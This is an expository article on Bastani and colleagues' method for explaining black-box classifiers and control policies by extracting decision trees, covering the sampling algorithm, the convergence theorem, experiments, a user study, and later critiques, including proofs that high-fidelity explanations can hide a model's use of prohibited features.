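# Osbert Bastani on Interpreting Black-Box Models via Model Extraction

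## The problem of explaining a black-box model with a decision tree

Model extraction is a method for explaining what a complex machine learning model does. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records its answers, and fits a simpler model that a person can read to those answers. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) proposed a version in which the simpler model is a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that ends in an answer. Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the paper with Carolyn Kim of Stanford University and Hamsa Bastani, also at Pennsylvania. They revised it several times, and the paper's figures below come from the last revision, dated January 2019, unless the text names another version.

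*Interpreting Black-Box Models via Model Extraction* calls a model a black box if a researcher can run it on any chosen input and the method does not use its inner workings, even if those workings are not secret. One of the two models in the paper is a random forest, which predicts diabetes risk from medical records by combining the votes of many decision trees. Its trees are open to inspection, but nobody can follow them all at once. The other model balances a pole on a moving cart and is essentially a lookup table, with no internal structure that could help explain it. Security researchers use "model extraction" to mean copying a model through its query interface. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* uses the term this way, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still does.

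Bastani and colleagues want explanations because deployed models have shown unexpected defects, of which they name three kinds. A model may rely on a correlation that is not causal. For example, if patients with a certain diagnosis do well because their doctors treat them early, a model may learn that the diagnosis means low risk, and its predictions may lead someone to stop the treatment. A model may also learn prejudices from its training data. Finally, the data a model is used on may differ from the data it learned from, a problem known as covariate shift. The paper gives an example from the records of two healthcare providers. At one, 30% of patients had the diagnosis code for "unspecified hyperlipidemia" (a form of high cholesterol) and 2% had the code for "mixed hyperlipidemia"; at the other, the shares were 18% and 19%. A model that learned to rely on one of those codes at the first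 provider could easily make errors at the second.

Ordinary testing is poor at catching these problems because test data usually come from the same source as the training data. They contain the same misleading correlations and coding habits, so a model that exploits them scores well. To find the problems, someone has to examine what the model relies on.

A decision tree makes that kind of inspection possible. Each test compares one feature of the input with a threshold, and the result determines which test comes next. A very small tree appears on a 2017 workshop poster that Bastani, Kim and Bastani also titled *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They extracted it from a model for the cart and pole, and it uses two tests to choose which way to push the cart. The push is to the left if the pole's velocity is at most −0.286 or its angle is at most −0.071, meaning that the pole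 is moving quickly to the left or already leans that way. Otherwise, the push is to the right.

Formally, an input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each internal node of the tree tests whether $x_i \le t$, where $i$ is the index of a feature and $t$ is a threshold, and has two child nodes, one for inputs that pass and one for inputs that fail. Each leaf holds a label, such as "high risk". An input starts at the top and moves down until it reaches a leaf, whose label is the tree's output. The test results along the path to a leaf, joined by "and", describe exactly which inputs reach it, so a reader can translate any leaf into a sentence about a group of patients. A tree with 31 nodes, the size Bastani and colleagues later showed people, has 15 tests and 16 leaves.

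### Three approaches to interpretability

A data scientist who wants to check a model could deploy a readable one, such as a decision tree or a rule list (a chain of if-then-else rules). The data scientist can then directly check the model that makes the decisions. According to Bastani and colleagues, this often means giving up some accuracy. They consider the tradeoff reasonable where avoiding unexpected defects matters more than accuracy, and give judicial decisions as an example. They say that trees learned with CART, the standard greedy algorithm for building a tree from a fixed dataset, often lack accuracy.

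The accuracy lost by using a decision tree instead of a black-box model depends on the problem. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, compared neural networks with trees learned directly from the same data by C4.5, another standard algorithm. On heart-disease records, the networks classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the trees 71.0%. On congressional voting records, the gap was only three points, 92.2% against 89.2%. A hospital might refuse to give up 13.5 points of accuracy for a model it can read, but readily give up three.

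Another approach keeps the accurate model and explains its predictions one by one. Such a local explanation might list the features that most influenced a single prediction, or fit a simple model to the black box's behaviour near a single input. Somebody must then check all, or at least a great many, of the explanations, which Bastani and colleagues call impractical for a model meant to run automatically. They do see a place for local explanations in critical medical diagnosis, where a doctor has to be sure of each prediction anyway and even a small loss of accuracy could lead to deaths. But even a large number of local explanations does not show how the model behaves as a whole.

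"Interpreting Black-Box Models via Model Extraction" uses a global explanation, a single readable model that approximates the black box over all its inputs. The data scientist studies this model once to look for defects, then deploys the black box with its accuracy intact. The earlier global methods the paper discusses mostly score each feature's overall influence. Such a score cannot show that a feature matters only for, say, patients over 50 with high cholesterol, but a path in a decision tree can.

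Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a local explanation can be short, but a global one is "necessarily complex" because it has to capture a highly nonlinear function. They chose decision trees because trees can represent complex functions compactly. They spend less time on a second problem, which is that the data scientist validates the tree but the black-box model makes the decisions, so the validation doesn't apply where the two disagree. They therefore claim only that if the tree is a good approximation and the data scientist validates it, unexpected defects are less likely.

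### Fidelity and accuracy

The tree's value as an explanation then depends on how closely it matches the black box, which Bastani and colleagues call fidelity. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which measures how often predictions are correct. Suppose a black box predicts whether each of ten patients has a disease and is right about six of them, and a tree agrees with the black box on nine of the ten. The black box's accuracy is 60%. The tree's fidelity is 90% regardless of which patients actually have the disease, because fidelity only compares the tree with the black box. The tree's accuracy is 70% if the black box was wrong about the one patient on whom they disagree, and 50% if it was right.

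Fidelity, or how closely the tree matches the black box, is the right measure for an explanation. A tree that corrected the black box's mistakes would predict better but explain the black box less well, because it would hide the mistakes the data scientist hopes to find. For example, the random forest for diabetes has an $F_1$ score of only 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, when measured against real diagnoses, so a tree that copied it perfectly would also score 0.24.

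Craven and Shavlik reported both measures for trees they extracted from neural networks. On heart-disease data, the trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases and were right on 81.8%. On data about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the trees were right on 87.6% of cases but agreed with the networks on only 85.7%. Anyone who used the promoter trees to explain the networks would have been misled in about one case in seven, despite the trees' accuracy.

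In the notation of Bastani and colleagues, $f$ is the black box, $T$ the tree and $X_{\text{test}}$ a set of inputs held back from training. Their basic measure is the share of those inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(T) = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{test}} : T(x) = f(x)\}|}{|X_{\text{test}}|}$$

where the vertical bars stand for the number of inputs in a set. When there are only two possible labels they switch to the $F_1$ score, treating the black box's answers as if they were the truth. The score combines precision (of the patients the tree labels high-risk, how many the black box also labels high-risk) with recall (of the patients the black box labels high-risk, how many the tree catches). The switch makes sense for rare conditions. If a black box flags one patient in ten and a tree flags nobody, they agree on 90% of patients, yet the tree has missed the only thing worth explaining.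 Its $F_1$ score is zero. Only 11.8% of the patients in the diabetes data had a diagnosis, so this could well happen there.

In its problem statement, the paper compares the tree with the black box on held-out test inputs, but in describing its experiments, it defines fidelity as the $F_1$ score on the original training inputs, relabelled by the black box. Scores on inputs that helped to build a tree tend to overstate its fidelity. The second definition may be a slip, since the paper also reports medians over 20 random splits into training and test sets, but the text does not make this clear.

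### Earlier work on imitating a model

Bastani and colleagues relate their algorithm to model compression, an earlier method of training a simple model on a complex model's outputs, which Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced in 2006. Ba and Caruana (2013) explain in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that an engineer passes unlabelled data through a large, accurate model, collects its scores, and trains a small model to reproduce them. The small model is never trained on the original labels. In the 2006 work, small neural networks were often as accurate as the large collections of models they imitated, with a thousandth of the parameters. Ba and Caruana note that a small model that imitated the large one perfectly would also make the same mistakes.

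More surprisingly, a small model can learn better from a large model's outputs than from the original labels. On a standard speech-recognition test, a shallow network that Ba and Caruana trained on the original labels got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong. A shallow network of about the same size, trained to imitate a group of nine deep networks, got 21.6% wrong. That was still well above the group's own error rate of 18.5%. Ba and Caruana attributed the gap to a lack of extra unlabelled data, which forced them to reuse the training set.

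Model compression aims to produce a model that takes little computation to run, and nobody needs to be able to read it. Bastani and colleagues use the same procedure but make the small model a decision tree, and they generate new inputs for it so that they are not limited to a fixed dataset. For classification, their tree gets less information per input than Ba and Caruana's small networks did, because it learns only from the label the black box picks, while those networks learned from numerical scores for every possible answer.

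The paper does not cite a closer precedent, TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik developed about a decade before model compression got its name. TREPAN queries a trained neural network and fits a decision tree to its predictions, generating new inputs for whichever branch it is growing. It uses the network purely as a black box, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could work on other opaque models too. The general idea of explaining a black box with an extracted tree was therefore not new in 2017, so the contribution of Bastani and colleagues must lie in how they sample, what they can prove, and what they learned by testing the trees on people.

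### The two papers and their central premise

Two papers from 2017 with easily confused titles present the method. The main paper first appeared as a preprint on 23 May 2017. A short paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), followed on 29 June, and the authors presented it as a poster at that year's workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). The poster has the main paper's title.

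The early poster covers six public datasets and three control problems, with both random forests and neural networks as black boxes, and gives examples of how the extracted trees can be used. In one example, the authors trained a random forest on breast-cancer data after deliberately leaving in a feature that revealed the outcome. That feature appeared in all ten extracted trees, and at the top of six. The last revision of the main paper drops most of this material to examine two models in more depth, and adds a study in which 46 graduate students answered questions about the explanations.

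That user study is not on the 2017 poster. It was in the main paper by 22 May 2018, because Bastani and colleagues mention it in the abstract of that version. It may have been added in the revision of 12 February 2018, when the file grew from 35 to 1,714 kilobytes, though file size is only weak evidence. Any claim that people find the trees easy to understand therefore depends on the later versions.

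The premise of the approach also changed. In the short paper's abstract, a good approximation means that "statistical properties" of the complex model appear in the simple one. By May 2018, the main paper claimed that a tree that approximates the model well mirrors the model's computation, and in January 2019 it used the term "reasoning process".

These are different claims, and the later ones are much stronger. The statistical version follows almost directly from high fidelity. If a tree and a black box agree on 95% of patients, the shares of patients they call high-risk can differ by at most five percentage points. There is no such simple link between fidelity and computation, because fidelity compares only outputs. Two models can give identical answers even if one uses a patient's age and the other uses the year of birth. Bastani's later work includes a proof that an explanation can match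 a model perfectly and still mislead. The value of the method depends on whether a well-matched tree shows how a model works, and on what a data scientist can safely conclude from one.

A decision tree can explain a black-box model only if it matches the model, and a close match is hard to get. Each test in a tree divides the data again. The training data for the diabetes model covered 404 patients, and after four or five tests a branch may hold only a dozen, too few to choose the next test with any confidence.

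## How the algorithm samples inputs and builds the tree

Bastani and colleagues use active sampling to make up for the shortage of patients. The black box can label any input, so when a branch of the tree holds only a dozen real patients, the algorithm generates a thousand artificial ones that belong in that branch, labels them with the black box, and uses the labels to choose the next test. This works well only if the artificial patients resemble real ones.

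### Sampling inputs for one leaf

The algorithm starts by fitting a probability distribution $\mathcal{P}$ to the training inputs. $\mathcal{P}$ is a mixture of $K$ Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions), with density

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j \, g_{j1}(x_1) \, g_{j2}(x_2) \cdots g_{jd}(x_d)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$, and $g_{ji}$ is its bell curve for feature $i$, with mean $\mu_{ji}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. To draw an artificial patient, the algorithm picks a component at random according to the weights, then draws each feature separately from that component's bell curve. The Gaussians are "axis-aligned", which means that the features are independent within a component. They can still be correlated in the mixture as a whole. If one component describes older patients with high cholesterol and another describes younger patients without it, age and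 cholesterol will rise together in the samples.

The algorithm then has to restrict the draws to one leaf. Each test limits a single feature, so even a long path comes down to at most one lower and one upper limit per feature. If a path contains both "age ≤ 70" and "age ≤ 60", only the second matters. Each leaf $N$ therefore corresponds to a box $C_N$, in which every feature $x_i$ lies between some $s_i$ and $t_i$ (either of which may be infinite). Because the features are independent within a component, the component's weight inside the box is a simple product:

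$$w'_j = w_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \bigl(\Phi(b_{ji}) - \Phi(a_{ji})\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. The terms $a_{ji}$ and $b_{ji}$ are the limits $s_i$ and $t_i$ measured in standard deviations from the component's mean, so $b_{ji} = (t_i - \mu_{ji})/\sigma_{ji}$. The sum of these weights, $Z$, is the share of $\mathcal{P}$ inside the box, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives the new component probabilities. The algorithm picks a component with these probabilities, then draws each feature from that component's normal distribution, cut off at $s_i$ and $t_i$ so that every draw lands in the box.

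For example, suppose $\mathcal{P}$ has two equally weighted components with means (0, 0) and (3, 0) and unit variances, and a leaf covers the inputs with $x_1 > 2$ and $x_2 \le 0$. The component at (0, 0) has 2.3% of its mass above $x_1 = 2$, and half of that has $x_2 \le 0$, so its weight in the box is 0.5 × 0.023 × 0.5, or about 0.006. The component at (3, 0) has 84.1% of its mass above $x_1 = 2$, so its weight is about 0.210. The box holds about 21.6% of $\mathcal{P}$, so the algorithm samples from the two components with new probabilities of about 0.026 and 0.974, respectively.

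### Choosing the next test

The algorithm labels the samples with the black box $f$ and looks for the test that best separates the labels. It measures how mixed a group of inputs is by its Gini impurity, the probability that two inputs drawn at random from the group have different labels. It then multiplies the impurity by the group's share of $\mathcal{P}$:

$$H(f, C) = \left(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\right) \cdot \Pr[C]$$

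The gain of a test is the amount by which it reduces this quantity:

$$G(i,t) = H(f, C_N) - \bigl(H(f, C_{\text{pass}}) + H(f, C_{\text{fail}})\bigr)$$

where $C_{\text{pass}}$ is the part of the box that passes the test $x_i \le t$, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the rest.

Suppose the black box labels 60% of the inputs in the box above as high-risk. The impurity is $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$, and multiplying by 0.216 gives $H \approx 0.104$. A test that cuts the box into equal halves, one 90% high-risk and the other 30%, lowers the total to 0.065, so its gain is about 0.039.

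The algorithm finds the best test for every leaf and splits the leaf where the gain is highest. Each new leaf gets the label that the black box most often gives to inputs that reach it. The process repeats until the tree reaches its size limit or no test has any gain. A tree with 31 nodes takes 15 rounds. For the diabetes model, Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 samples to choose each test and another 1,000 to decide which leaf to split.

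Because the gain depends on a leaf's share of $\mathcal{P}$, the algorithm concentrates on leaves that many inputs reach. With two labels, splitting a leaf that holds 1% of $\mathcal{P}$ gains at most 0.005, even if the test separates the labels perfectly.

These formulas, which come from the main paper, are the ones to use when implementing the algorithm. The gain formula in *Interpretability via Model Extraction* lacks the square on the probabilities, so it always equals zero. That paper does explain why the algorithm is greedy, choosing one test at a time without looking ahead. This approach is fast and puts the more relevant features near the top of the tree.

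### Born-again trees and TREPAN

A simpler way to sample from a box is rejection sampling, which draws from all of $\mathcal{P}$ and discards whatever falls outside the box. In the example above, 1,000 samples would take only about 4,600 draws. The number of draws grows quickly with depth. If every test halves the mass, a leaf ten levels down holds about a thousandth of $\mathcal{P}$, and 1,000 samples take about a million draws. Rare features shrink the mass even faster. If two unrelated diagnoses each affect 2% of patients, the branch for patients with both holds only 0.04% of $\mathcal{P}$.

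Born-again trees, which Breiman and Shang introduced in 1996, use rejection sampling. According to Bastani and colleagues, this is why the born-again algorithm cannot generate many new training points at the deeper levels of the tree. Rejection sampling produces exactly the same distribution if given enough draws, but it is inefficient because it discards many of them. The discarded draws require no queries to the black box, since only the inputs that are kept need labels.

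Craven and Shavlik had already solved this problem with TREPAN, which generates only inputs that satisfy all the earlier tests on the path. They used at least 1,000 examples per test, including real and generated ones. TREPAN also grows the most promising leaf first. It ranks leaves by multiplying the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree.

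Bastani and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work that used rejection sampling to learn trees from a model's outputs. That contrast holds for born-again trees but not for TREPAN. They add less to TREPAN, which draws each feature from its own overall distribution and ignores correlations. Their mixture can capture some of those correlations. TREPAN's tests can combine features (for example, "at least two of these three conditions hold"), while theirs use one feature each. They did not run TREPAN in their experiments, so their results don't show whether the mixture produces better trees.

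### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Bastani's group also offers a proof. With unlimited samples, the algorithm would know every gain exactly and would build one particular tree, $T^*$, which they call the exact greedy tree. Their Theorem 3.4 concerns the tree $\hat{T}$ that the algorithm extracts with $n$ samples per estimate. For any $\epsilon, \delta > 0$ there is an $n$ such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

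$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}[\hat{T}(x) = T^*(x)] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the density of $\mathcal{P}$ is continuous, bounded, and zero outside some bounded region. Gaussians have infinite tails, so meeting this assumption strictly requires cutting the tails off, but this changes very little. The theorem also assumes that there are no exact ties for the best test at any node or the best label at any leaf. For simplicity, Bastani and colleagues consider only trees that have every node down to a fixed depth.

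The proof works down from the root, which every input reaches in both trees. Suppose that nearly the same inputs reach a node $M$ in $\hat{T}$ and the matching node $M^*$ in $T^*$. Then with enough samples, the estimated gain is close to the exact gain at every threshold. The exact gain has a single highest point, $t^*$, and is clearly lower everywhere except near it, so the estimated best threshold $t$ must be close to $t^*$. The two trees then send nearly the same inputs to the child nodes $N$ and $N^*$:

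$$D_N \le D_M + p_{\max}\,|t - t^*|$$

Here $D_N$ measures the mismatch between the inputs that reach the two child nodes, and $D_M$ measures the mismatch at their parents. The last term is an upper bound on the probability mass between the two thresholds, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest density of $\mathcal{P}$. Both terms shrink as $n$ grows, and the argument repeats at the next level. At each leaf, the most common label is more common than the others by some margin, so enough samples will identify it. The authors write out the main step for a single feature and call the general case a straightforward extension.

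The theorem does not show how well $T^*$ matches the black box. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square and the black box outputs 1 when $x_1 > x_2$. A tree with one test can agree with it on at most 75% of inputs, however many samples are drawn. The theorem guarantees that sampling error vanishes, but the error from using a small, greedily built tree remains.

The theorem also doesn't give a rate, so a data scientist cannot use it to decide how many samples to draw. That number depends on how much the best test's gain exceeds the runner-up's. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, developed a statistical test for this. The number of samples needed to separate two candidate tests grows with the inverse square of the difference in their gains, so halving the difference quadruples the samples. In a simulation with five features, they extracted a tree from the same random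 forest 100 times. They got the same tree every time only when they allowed up to a million samples per node. However, the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million barely changed that.

High fidelity therefore takes far fewer samples than a reproducible tree. In *Distillation Decision Tree*, Lu and Lee (2022) prove that for a single feature sampled evenly over an interval, with a unique best threshold, the error in the threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Choosing between features that are almost equally good takes more samples, and that choice matters most to someone reading the tree.

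### Stability and fidelity in the experiments

Bastani and colleagues measured stability on the diabetes model by extracting ten trees and comparing every pair, node by node. With 2,000 samples, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold, compared with 22% for born-again trees, which use rejection sampling. With 20,000 samples, the figures rose to 67% and 25%, so a third of the nodes still differed between extractions. The measure is strict, because one change near the top of a tree can shift everything below it. Even so, the diabetes trees interpreted in the paper came from only 1,000 samples, so it is safer for a data scientist to extract several trees and rely only on the splits that recur.

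The fidelity results are more reassuring. On the diabetes model, the extracted trees beat both CART and born-again trees at every size tested. Bastani and his coauthors also compared their algorithm with CART on 12 other models, ten for prediction and two for control. Their short paper describes the CART baseline as a tree trained on the original inputs with the black box's labels, so the methods differ mainly in the new algorithm's use of artificial inputs. The table gives the ten prediction results, where higher $F_1$ and lower squared error are better.

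| Dataset | Measure | Random forest: extracted tree | Random forest: CART | Neural network: extracted tree | Neural network: CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | $F_1$ | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | $F_1$ | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | $F_1$ | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

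The extracted tree scored better in all 12 comparisons. The 12 models come from only seven problems, but if the methods were equally good, the extracted tree would win on all seven by chance only once in 128 tries. The size of the advantage is less certain. The gain in $F_1$ ranges from 0.003 for the dermatology forest to 0.082 for the prostate cancer forest, and the prostate data cover just 97 patients. "Interpreting Black-Box Models via Model Extraction" also does not report how much the scores varied between random splits of the data. Active sampling probably helps, though often by only one or two points.

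### Unrealistic inputs

The diabetes model is the hardest case for the sampling distribution, because it has 384 features and only 404 patients in its training data. Each Gaussian needs 384 means and 384 standard deviations. Bastani and colleagues do not report how many Gaussians they used, but with ten, each would have about 40 patients for estimating those 768 numbers. Many of the features are diagnoses that a patient either has or doesn't, but the formulas treat every feature as a continuous number. Bastani and colleagues write that the method extends easily to categorical features, but they do not explain how they handled them.

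If the artificial patients are unrealistic, some of the tree's few tests may describe how the black box treats people who could not exist. Correlated features worsen this problem because each component draws them separately. The fidelity scores come from real held-out inputs, so they suggest that unrealistic samples did less harm than too little data would have, though the datasets in the table have at most 34 features. Both 2017 papers list more expressive input distributions as future work, which seems to be the most useful improvement.

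### Later theory and better trees

Greedy splitting can miss a good tree. Suppose a black box labels patients high-risk if they have exactly one of two unrelated conditions, each of which affects half of all patients. Testing for either condition alone has no gain, so the exact greedy algorithm stops with a single leaf, which agrees with the black box half the time. A tree with three tests would match it perfectly. The theorem's assumption about ties excludes this exact case, but in a near-tie the algorithm would still split on a mostly irrelevant feature if that feature had a slightly larger gain than either condition.

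Theorists have known since 1976 that building optimal trees is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has one. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) lists exact algorithms published since 2017 as computers became faster. The problem remains hard even when an algorithm can query the black box. In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) prove that if a black box is exactly equivalent to a tree with $s$ leaves, finding a closely matching tree with at most $Cs$ leaves is NP-hard for any constant $C$. They had already proved the case of exactly $s$ leaves in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023). These results make it unlikely that any fast black-box method can guarantee a nearly smallest tree in general. But they are worst-case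 results about specially constructed functions, so extracting a good tree from an ordinary random forest may be much easier.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gets around the difficulty by looking inside the model. The algorithm assumes that a neural network has in effect learned a decision tree, and that a weighted sum of the network's internal activations shows whether an input has passed the tests on any given path. It searches for combinations of tests that can be detected this way, starting with single tests and extending only the ones it finds. It then builds the best tree from these combinations without choosing greedily. Under these assumptions, and with evenly distributed yes/no inputs, it runs in polynomial time. In an experiment with 100 yes/no features, Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees of depth five. At the most thorough setting,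 the algorithm checked about 0.02% of the possible combinations, and the recovered trees were right on at least 97% of inputs in all five runs.

Boix-Adserà also proves that when a perfect match is possible, a close match needs few samples, in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$. The main difficulty in that case is finding the right tree, which more samples do not solve. This weakens the case for treating every model as a black box. The diabetes model, for example, is a random forest whose trees can be inspected. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), which shares only a name with Breiman and Shang's algorithm, studies how to build the smallest single tree that exactly reproduces such a forest. That tree may be too large to read, but it would show how much the 31-node version leaves out.

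More complex models may be harder to match with any readable tree. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) covers local explanations, which only have to match a neural network near a single input. Even there, the fidelity of ordinary decision trees did not keep up as the networks became more complex, because tests on one feature at a time approximate curved boundaries poorly. Trees with soft tests, which replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, did better. A global tree is harder to fit because it has to match the model across the whole input distribution, so the high scores on the forests and networks of 2017 are weak evidence about much larger models.

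A tree can also have a high average score and still fail seriously on a small group. Since the gain depends on a group's share of $\mathcal{P}$, a small tree may never test for a feature that decides the outcome for only 1% of people. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves, for a simple setting, that a black box can make plainly discriminatory decisions that do not show up in a decision tree fitted to it.

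## What people learn from an extracted tree, and when it misleads them

Even a tree that closely matches the black box is useful only if people read it correctly. Bastani and colleagues expect data scientists to be the main readers of extracted trees, so they tested whether 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could read them correctly.

### The user study

The students answered questions about a 31-node extracted tree and a rule list, each of which explained the diabetes forest. For the cart and pole, they answered questions about a 15-node tree and a decision set, which is an unordered collection of if-then rules.

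The five diabetes questions asked what an explanation implied about particular patients. One asked whether the tree classified people over 50 as high-risk if they were otherwise healthy and took no medication. Another described a hospital programme to help smokers quit and asked which group of patients it should target to reduce diabetes risk. Answering it required finding the part of the tree where smoking makes a difference.

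Students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), even though the tree was much larger. A rule in a rule list applies only if every rule above it has failed, and many students lost track of this. One question required them to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. For the cart and pole, the difference between the tree and the decision set was not statistically significant.

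The researchers had to adapt the answer options to each explanation, so some of the gap may come from differences in the questions. All the students knew how to program, so the result is weak evidence of how well a doctor or a judge would read a tree.

The study tested whether students could read the explanation, not whether they could predict the black box. A student who correctly reported what the tree implied got the mark even if the forest behaved differently. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the answers held for the forest. For questions about a prediction, they took the forest's most common label among artificial patients who met the question's condition. For questions about an intervention, they computed the change in the forest's average output:

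$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C, \mathrm{do}(C')] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C]$$

Here $C$ describes the patients, for example smokers over 41, and $\mathrm{do}(C')$ means setting a feature to a new value, such as turning smokers into non-smokers. A negative result means the intervention lowers the predicted risk. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions checked, and the rule list's matched on three. Four questions are too few to show that the tree's answers hold in general. For the cart and pole, every answer from both explanations matched.

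### What the trees revealed

The most useful discovery came from a branch of the diabetes tree for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. The tree classified these patients as low-risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high-risk if they had none. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes risk. After examining the tree, the physician suggested that a patient with one of them on record has probably seen a doctor in the past year, and the doctor may have recommended ways to lower the risk of diabetes.

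The patient records fit this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous doctor's visits had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with one visit, although people who have seen a doctor would normally be sicker. The effect of the diagnoses was also statistically significant in the forest itself, so it was not an artifact of the extracted tree. A tree for the second healthcare provider had a similar branch, starting with chest pain.

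A hospital that used this forest to allocate preventive care could take that care away from patients who were doing well because of it. The problem would not have shown up in scores of each feature's overall influence, because none of the diagnoses in the branch ranked among the forest's top 40 features. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

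The forest's $F_1$ score is only 0.24, so it is poor evidence about diabetes itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not show how the world works, because a model can predict an outcome without sharing its causes. They think such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from outside the model. In the diabetes case, the tree supplied the hypothesis, and the physician and the patient records supported it. A data scientist who just wants to find faults in the forest only has to confirm that it behaves as the tree suggests.

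*Interpretability via Model Extraction* gives a fairness example, using random forests that predict students' grades. Gender appeared in seven of ten extracted trees, below features such as grades in other classes, and in five of those seven it affected predictions for students who already had low grades. In the two trees with the largest effects, the subgroup the tree identified accounted for about two-thirds of the forest's overall dependence on gender.

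The cart-pole tree also showed a bias in the policy, because the direction of the push depended on the cart's position even though the physics is the same everywhere. Bastani and colleagues think this happened because every simulation starts from a similar place, which makes position and velocity highly correlated, so the policy can use either one. An extracted tree can also substitute one correlated feature for another, so it may split on a feature that the black box does not use.

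### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, considers this a reason not to explain black boxes at all when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell when.

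Rudin thinks a more important misconception is that a close match shows which features a model uses. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation based on race could therefore match such a model well even if the model never uses race. Rudin says the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

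Rudin's alternative is to use a readable model from the start. She says this often sacrifices little accuracy when the features are meaningful, and that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Some of Bastani's results support this. On the breast-cancer data, a 31-node extracted tree had an $F_1$ score of 0.942 against the true outcomes, compared with 0.966 for the forest it was extracted from. A hospital might well deploy the tree despite that loss. The 13.5-point gap that Craven and Shavlik found on heart-disease records is harder to accept, though Rudin objects to comparing modern black boxes with decades-old tree algorithms.

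### A perfect match that misleads

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) then proved a version of Rudin's point about features. Their example has two features that always have the same value, $x_1 = x_2$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The black box outputs 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. They agree on every input that occurs, so the explanation has perfect fidelity. But if $x_1$ is harmless and $x_2$ is a feature the black box should not use, the explanation hides the problem by showing only $x_1$.

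This example contradicts the stronger form of the 2017 method's premise, that a tree which approximates a model well also mirrors its computation. It also shows that Rudin's argument about perfect explanations depends on which inputs count, because an explanation can match a model on all real inputs without being the same model.

Features rarely agree perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. They call an explanation acceptable if it includes the features users want and omits the ones they consider prohibited. Let $L$ be the share of inputs on which two models disagree, $B$ the black box, and $E$ its best explanation of any kind. Then there is an acceptable explanation $E^+$ with

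$$L(E^+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

The term $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between $B$ and the best acceptable substitute for it, which may itself be a complex model. It is small when the other features predict the prohibited ones, as a postcode can predict race. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by requiring the explanation of that substitute to be acceptable too. If the three quantities are 2%, 1% and 1%, some acceptable explanation matches the black box on at least 95% of inputs without showing that the black box uses a prohibited feature.

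To test whether such explanations change people's minds, Lakkaraju and Bastani ran a study on bail decisions. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to exclude race and gender, and to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

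| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the desired features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the desired features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

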